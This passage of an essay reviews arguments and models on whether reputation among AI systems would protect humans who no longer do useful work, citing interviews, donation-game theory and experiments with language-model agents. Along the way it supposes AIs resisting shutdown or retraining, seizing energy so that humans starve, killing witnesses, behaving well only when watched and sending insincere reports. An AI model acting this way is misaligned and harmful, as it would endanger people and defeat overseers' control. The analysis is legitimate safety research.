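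Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, comes closer to a full argument. In an interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property. He allows that humans may eventually do no useful work and live off land, shares and other assets. He expects AI systems to leave those assets alone, because confiscating them would alarm every other owner. He points out that property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and that the other 49 states have enough votes to change the constitution and take it. One reason they don't is that each would wonder whether it was next. He imagines three grades of AI systems and argues that the weakest would object to robbing humans, since they too will probably be useless one day and still own savings.

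Assadi describes fear of setting a precedent, which differs from concern for one's own reputation. If a thousand AI systems benefit equally from secure property, one that robs a human keeps everything it takes and bears only about a thousandth of the damage to the common rule. It needs another reason to hold back, such as the risk of losing its peers' help. Assadi's argument explains why AI systems might want a rule that protects humans, and reputation could explain why each of them would obey it.

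Assadi's historical evidence applies poorly to humans who produce nothing. He says that after the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But the people affected included those who produced the goods. If humans produced nothing, taking their property would reduce output only by frightening the AI systems that did the work. Filan doubts that it would frighten them, because they could take property only from those who do no useful work. Assadi replies that these AI systems will eventually do no useful work either.

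Others base their hopes on trade. People often dismiss trade between humans and advanced AI by saying that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that the reason is that we can't communicate with ants, not that they are weak. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day if we could tell them what we wanted. AI systems can talk to humans, so they would not face this obstacle. But she accepts that humans may at some point be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us.

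Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law puts humans and advanced AI in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI company will want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, the system will want to resist, and each side does best to disable the other first. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides could profit from many small trades, which together would be worth more in the long run than disabling the other side.

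Filan (2025), in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, asked Salib whether reputation could serve the same purpose without the contracts. Salib thinks reputation mostly works on top of law. If an AI company can legally empty its AI's wallet, for example, the AI has no recourse. He adds that systems based on reputation alone tend to be small, tight communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, but Salib and Goldstein expect the AI economy to be vast and full of strangers.

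However, Salib says the dilemma disappears if an AI is so powerful that it has nothing to fear from humans. If humans also have nothing to sell, neither retaliation nor trade protects them. The argument from reputation matters most in that case, because other AI systems would do the rewarding and punishing.

### What helping humans would cost

As before, helping benefits the helper overall if (u/d) × w × b exceeds c, where u/d is how often an individual needs help relative to how often others ask it for help, and w is the share of potential donors who are able to give it. Greater capability should lower c, as it does in Jones's model, and this favours humans. A system that can design a vaccine in a minute gives up very little by doing so.

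But people also occupy land and consume energy, and becoming more skilled does not reduce what AI systems give up by leaving these to them. Suppose humans use 1% of the energy supply and AI output is proportional to the energy available. Leaving humans their share lowers potential AI output by 1%, however much AI systems can produce from each unit of energy. The percentage falls only if the total supply grows faster than human consumption.

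Salib and Goldstein argue that if energy is the resource that limits AI systems, those systems would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. If computer chips were the limit instead, this conflict wouldn't arise, because humans don't need chips to live. Assadi calls it silly to expect AI systems to kill people for the matter in their bodies, since most of the matter humans control is elsewhere. Filan agrees, but points out that people need some of that other matter to survive.

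### Whether an AI would need anyone's help

Stronger agents can usually help others more easily, but they also tend to need less help themselves. An AI with no needs that others can meet has no use for a good reputation. AI systems can reach that point in an unusual way, by copying themselves and having the copies do the work.

Yet even an AI that is better than everyone else at everything may benefit from other agents' work. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, and which finds ten with each hour of chip time. Maintaining its own servers takes five hours of chip time, in which it could have found 50 primes. A human will do the job in exchange for a vaccine formula that takes the AI one hour to produce. By hiring the human, the AI saves four hours and finds 40 more primes. The gain would disappear if the AI had to give the human chip time, its scarce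 resource, and the human needed more than the five hours the AI would use to do the job itself.

Humans who can maintain servers are not low-capacity recipients, and an AI has a direct reason to keep them alive. Comparative advantage matters indirectly for humans with nothing to sell, because it suggests that strong AI systems may go on needing one another, so that a good reputation among them stays valuable.

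### How many strong agents there would be

A single dominant AI would have no peers to judge it. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that intelligent machines would find it economical to communicate so closely that they acted as one. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to "decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He welcomed this because he feared conflict between separate machines and wanted a single one under United Nations control. But the merger would also remove the peers whose judgments reputation depends on.

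Large numbers of copies could have a similar effect. Suppose a share s of an AI's potential helpers are copies that will help it whatever it has done. Only the rest can punish it by withholding help, so helping humans pays if

(u/d) × w × (1 − s) × b > c.

Suppose an AI needs help as often as others ask it for help (u/d = 1), w is 1, and b is four times c. Reputation then stops giving the AI a reason to help once its copies make up three quarters of the potential helpers. If the AI needs help only half as often, the limit falls to one half. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because coordination among many copies could remove the incentives that their legal proposal creates.

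### Whether other AI systems could see its conduct

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game of unlimited length in which only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does. If neither can tell anyone else, refusing every time is the only equilibrium. If recipients publicly report what donors did, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, as long as agents give the next round a weight of at least c/b.

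When the recipient is a human, this requires AI systems to listen to human reports and believe them. An AI that killed the humans it robbed would also remove the witnesses. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Other AI systems would surely notice if humanity vanished, but they might not know which system was responsible.

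In other respects, AI conduct may be easier to observe than human conduct. Filan notes that developers can log an AI's training data and examine its artificial neurons more easily than anyone can examine a brain. Observers might then learn about its motives as well as its acts. Salib and Goldstein recommend against comprehensive privacy rights for AI systems, because the systems could use that privacy to develop dangerous capabilities in secret. Limiting their privacy would also make it harder for them to hide mistreatment of humans.

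Kim and Murase found that rare observation can motivate helping as well as frequent observation does, if unseen acts don't change a donor's reputation. This works only if donors don't know when they are being watched. An AI that could tell would help humans only when its peers were watching.

### Whether conduct towards humans would count

An AI's conduct has no effect on its reputation if other AI systems don't care about it, even when they can see it perfectly. AI observers that followed the leading eight rules would excuse most neglect of humans, because people who can never help are usually in bad standing. State-dependent reciprocity would also leave humans outside the group of able agents who help one another.

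Filan points out that humans respect one another's lives and property but kill pigs, even though they could worry that AI systems will one day treat them as they treat weaker animals. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about this, whereas AI systems will know that more advanced ones are coming. Filan replies that most people who work on AI risk have thought about it and still aren't vegetarians, as far as he can tell. This evidence is informal, and those people may doubt that future AI systems would follow their example. But it does show that people can expect to meet something stronger without becoming kinder to the weak.

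He also argues that animals differ from humans because they can't understand a bargain and don't respect others' rights. He thinks a better comparison is between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi adds the condition that both must have originated in the same system of property rights.

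The condition fits the models well, because both generous and ungenerous norms can be stable, so the starting point matters. In Jones's simulations without compromise, whichever norm is common at first eventually takes over. If the first powerful AI systems join an economy in which robbing humans is already disgraceful, that norm could last. If they form their own norms from scratch, nothing in the models favours including humans. When Jones's generous norm starts out rare, it spreads only because group members share ancestors, and AI systems share none with humans. Copies of an AI are in effect close relatives of one another, but helping humans would not help the copies multiply.

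As AI systems lose less by helping, it seems possible for a minority of them to protect humans by refusing to help systems that mistreat humans. Suppose humans make nine of every ten requests for help, and an AI loses 1% as much by helping a human as it gains when a peer helps it. If all its peers consider how it treats humans when deciding whether to help it, each act of help brings back on average ten times what the AI loses. If half of its potential helpers are copies that help it regardless, and only half of the others consider how it treats humans, it still gets back 2.5 times what it loses. If the share of copies rises to nine tenths, it gets back only half of what it loses and does better to neglect humans. If there are no copies, it is enough for a tenth of its peers to consider how it treats humans.

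But these peers also need an incentive to punish. If most AI systems don't count conduct towards humans, they will regard an AI that neglects humans as being in good standing, and will think badly of anyone who refuses to help it. Let V be the value of a good reputation with everyone, c′ the cost of one AI helping another, and h the share of AI systems that count conduct towards humans. Under simple standing, helping the offender earns approval from both sides. An AI gains by refusing only if the c′ it saves is worth more than the majority's good opinion:

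c′ > (1 − h)V.

Under simple standing, if c′ is a quarter of V, at least 75% of AI systems must count conduct towards humans before a system gains by refusing to help an offender. Under stern judging, the required share falls to 37.5%, because systems that count this conduct also think badly of anyone who helps the offender. Both shares rise as c′ falls, because refusing saves less. As c′ approaches zero, the required share approaches 100% under simple standing and 50% under stern judging. When help requires little of the helper, it is therefore easier to motivate helping but harder to motivate punishing neglect.

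### Whether something stronger might come along

Assadi's argument about the fear of being next relies on reversals of fortune, but the reversal he has in mind is permanent. Unlike a hungry vampire bat, which may find food tomorrow, an obsolete AI never becomes strong again, so it could need support for a very long time.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI spends c per period on supporting the weak while it is strong, and becomes obsolete with probability p per period. After that it receives b per period for good, as long as it never refused to support others. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next period relative to the present one. Supporting the weak pays if

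δ × p × b / (1 − δ) > c.

The table gives the value that b/c must exceed.

| Chance of becoming obsolete per period (p) | Patient AI (δ = 0.99) | Less patient AI (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 111 |

A patient AI that expects to be overtaken fairly soon has a strong reason to keep such a system going. It needs no help from its present peers, so the argument holds even when u/d is zero among the strong.

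One difficulty, however, is that the obsolete AI must keep its good reputation after it can no longer help anyone. Under the leading eight rules, it would lose that reputation soon after it began failing to help. AI systems that want protection once they are obsolete would therefore need to excuse those that cannot help. If that excuse applied to everyone unable to help, it would also protect humans.

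But a narrower rule could protect retired AI systems without protecting humans. It might cover only AI systems, or only those who had helped others while they could. Humans might qualify as past helpers because they built the first AI systems, but the strong would save resources by leaving them out. An AI that fears obsolescence has a reason to support a rule that covers itself, but that fear alone doesn't give it a reason to cover humans too.

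The other difficulty is that if everyone knew a certain generation of AI would never become obsolete, that generation would have no reason to support earlier ones. The generation before it could then expect no support and would stop giving it too, and so on back to the present. Zhu and colleagues prove the equivalent result that nobody ever helps in a donation game with a known final round. Cooperation can survive if progress merely might stop, because that possibility only lowers p. Assadi also suggests that AI systems might want to retire and enjoy their wealth even without further progress, though his argument doesn't depend on this. If retirement were attractive enough, capable systems would have a reason to pose as obsolete, which would make a generous excuse hard to sustain.

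### Agents that people train or design

In evolutionary models, strategies spread because they earn higher payoffs. AI developers can train a system to help humans whether or not helping benefits the system. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, feared that intelligent machines would end the rough equality of intelligence among members of society, and with it the trend towards social equality. But he also pointed out that we can design the motives of machines, whereas we have to accept the competitive motives that humans evolved with. An AI that valued human welfare for its own sake would not need the approval of other AI systems as a reason to help.

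Payoffs could still matter in the long run. If the systems that earn the most acquire more computing power and make more copies of themselves, those that spend less on humans may gradually become more common. Selection would then act on AI systems much as it does in the models, unless developers or laws prevented it. Developers would also have to succeed in training every powerful system to care about humans. Assadi cites the apparent affection of Anthropic's Claude for humans as evidence that such training is possible. Filan replies that this reveals little about what competing AI models will value.

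Learning can also produce helpfulness that lasts only because an agent has not explored the alternatives. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents use Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. They usually choose the action with the highest estimate, but pick one at random with probability ε. In a one-shot donation game without reputation, refusing always pays more. Yet agents that start out optimistic enough can keep cooperating most of the time if

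ε < 1 − √(c/b).

When b is four times c, they can do so as long as they act at random less than half the time. If they act at random more often, this cooperation disappears. An AI's good behaviour during training therefore doesn't show that it has learned a stable reason to help. The study also uses a stricter test of stability than comparing payoffs averaged over a whole strategy. Each prescribed action has to be the best choice in the situation where the agent takes it.

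### AI agents in reputation games

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI agents can respond to reputation. Zhu and colleagues tested agents built on eight language models and told each agent to pursue its own interest. In their donation game, agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never help the donor in return. After each encounter, the recipient can send everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Each agent considers these messages and its own experience when deciding whether to help.

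Without gossip, self-interested agents should never help in this game. The table shows how often agents built on four chat models did so.

| Model | Share of encounters in which the donor helped, without gossip |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% |

Gossip consistently increased cooperation. Agents gradually shut out those that kept refusing to cooperate, and they could discount false reports by checking them against what they had seen. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the messages, from which agents also learned what conduct the community expected.

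Zhu and colleagues found that models built for step-by-step reasoning followed incentives more closely than chat models. The reasoning models helped when a good reputation made it worthwhile and refused when it didn't, whereas chat models sometimes helped even at a loss. None of the four models in the table is among the strongest systems of late 2026, but if the pattern holds for stronger ones, better reasoning would make AI systems behave more like the self-interested agents in the theory. Humans would then be less able to rely on unrewarded kindness, and it would matter more whether the norm among AI systems rewarded helping humans.

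*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes an earlier system that also combines reputation with gossip among language-model agents. After an encounter, an agent decides whether it is satisfied or annoyed enough to gossip, then picks a listener based on the relationships and reputations it has recorded. Zhu and colleagues object that the population includes altruistic agents from the start, so the work doesn't show that purely self-interested agents would cooperate.

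Reinforcement learners, which improve through trial and reward, face a harder task. The reward for an action comes only after the action has changed how others judge the agent and those judgements have changed how third parties treat it. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, designed a method that traces this chain mathematically, using the agent's own models of how others behave. They placed one learner among opponents who followed fixed versions of simple standing (L3) or stern judging (L6), without telling the learner which reputation signals meant "good". Donors could give any amount between zero and full help.

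The learner worked out whom to help and what to report about others, and reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Four other learning methods (DPG, DDPG, TD3 and LR2) ended up treating everyone the same in every test that required discrimination. Simpler learners did better in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, where agents that began by refusing everyone could learn the behaviour for each of the leading eight rules.

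The success of Lin and colleagues' learner is encouraging for humans only if the established norm protects them, because a learner that can discover whom its community wants it to help can also discover whom it can safely ignore. The learner also chooses its reports about other agents for their effect on its own future rewards, so the judgements it reports may not be sincere.

None of these experiments gave agents unequal capacity to help. In the studies by Zhu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, and in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, every agent could give the same benefit at the same cost. Chen's language-model agents had unequal wealth, but each had the same ten points to give in every round. A small change to the game of Zhu and colleagues would directly test the effect of unequal capacity. Researchers could leave some agents with nothing to give, tell the others, and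 let an onlooker do the reporting. They could then see whether the onlooker criticises a capable agent for refusing to help one with nothing to give, and whether the other agents withhold their help as a result.
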